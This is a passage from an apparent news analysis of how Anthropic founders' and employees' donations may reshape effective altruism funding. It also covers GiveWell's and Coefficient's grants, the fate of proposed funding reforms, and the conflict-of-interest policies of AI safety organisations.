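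Besides the founders, the new donors include Anthropic's staff and the company itself. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part in the company's donation-matching scheme, and that some early employees could have their gifts matched three to one. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the November price, into a fund it will own. As the sceptic predicted, that money will pass through the movement only if Anthropic chooses to send it there.

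Nobody yet knows how much will reach the causes effective altruists favour. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and people do not always keep their pledges. But some organisations are already expanding. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecast grants of close to $1 billion for the year, up from $418 million in 2025. The commitment came from Coefficient, which raised its support in July because it expected much more money for such work. Berger said then that he did not expect Coefficient to be "an overwhelmingly dominant" player.

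The new donors will probably make the movement less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. If hundreds of employees each choose where to give, a charity that one of them turns down can ask another, which is an improvement on 2024. Wild Animal Initiative, which works in one of the fields that Good Ventures left, has already been in touch with a couple of the new donors. Its director told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and that he saw a large role for mid-sized donors.

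However, their fortunes all depend on Anthropic shares. The founders' pledge is worth far more than it was in March because the company's valuation rose. If that valuation fell back to $380 billion, about three-quarters of the $112 billion would disappear, and having seven founders instead of one would not reduce the loss. As one donor pointed out to Transformer, gifts from honestly earned shares would at least be safe from the kind of clawback that followed FTX. ConcernedEAs had asked institutions to halve their reliance on both EA funders and technology billionaires by January 2028, and replacing a Facebook fortune with several Anthropic fortunes does not meet that target.

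The donors also have close ties to effective altruism's established funders. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the work on the company's latest safety policy, which recommends that AI companies have outside bodies review their safety claims. He has also noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might do these reviews. It matters little whether a donor who buys bed nets works in AI, but donors to AI safety could end up paying for the scrutiny of their own employer. Groups that want to halt the company's work will probably get little from them. If many of these donors give through Coefficient, its staff will have even more influence over the field.

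### What became of the reforms

The search for more donors has gone further than ConcernedEAs' other proposals about money, and MacAskill and Moskovitz also wanted it. Coefficient presented its part in that search as a long-held plan and did not credit ConcernedEAs.

ConcernedEAs wanted the big funders split up by January 2026. Coefficient is still one organisation. EA Funds had separated from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a move MacAskill thought had worked pretty well, but according to Moore, the Centre had acquired it by May 2026. The Centre, which runs the movement's main conferences, now also owns the funds that even opponents of the reforms had suggested as a place to try more democratic methods.

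Regranting continues in a different form. Coefficient gives money to organisations such as Blueprint Biosecurity to pass on, and it has contributed to funds run by others, so people outside its staff make some of the funding decisions. This differs from the Future Fund's scheme, which used individual regrantors and which MacAskill had hoped someone would restart.

Outside review of grantmakers exists on a small scale. Giving What We Can evaluates the evaluators that donors rely on, including the Long-Term Future Fund, and decides whether to rely on them itself. This resembles Cremer's idea of having people outside a funding committee judge its decisions, but the reviewers are specialists at another EA organisation rather than a random sample of members.

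Conflict-of-interest policies vary widely among the AI safety groups most likely to attract Anthropic money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from the large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees. Transformer's own publisher refuses such gifts, though its main funder is Coefficient.

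Publishing every funding source, with amounts, was supposed to take six months. Nearly three years later, the commenter on jenn's post was still proposing that organisations disclose funding from AI company insiders. Moore's table of how much money each organisation moved is the best evidence on how concentrated the funding is, but it remains private.
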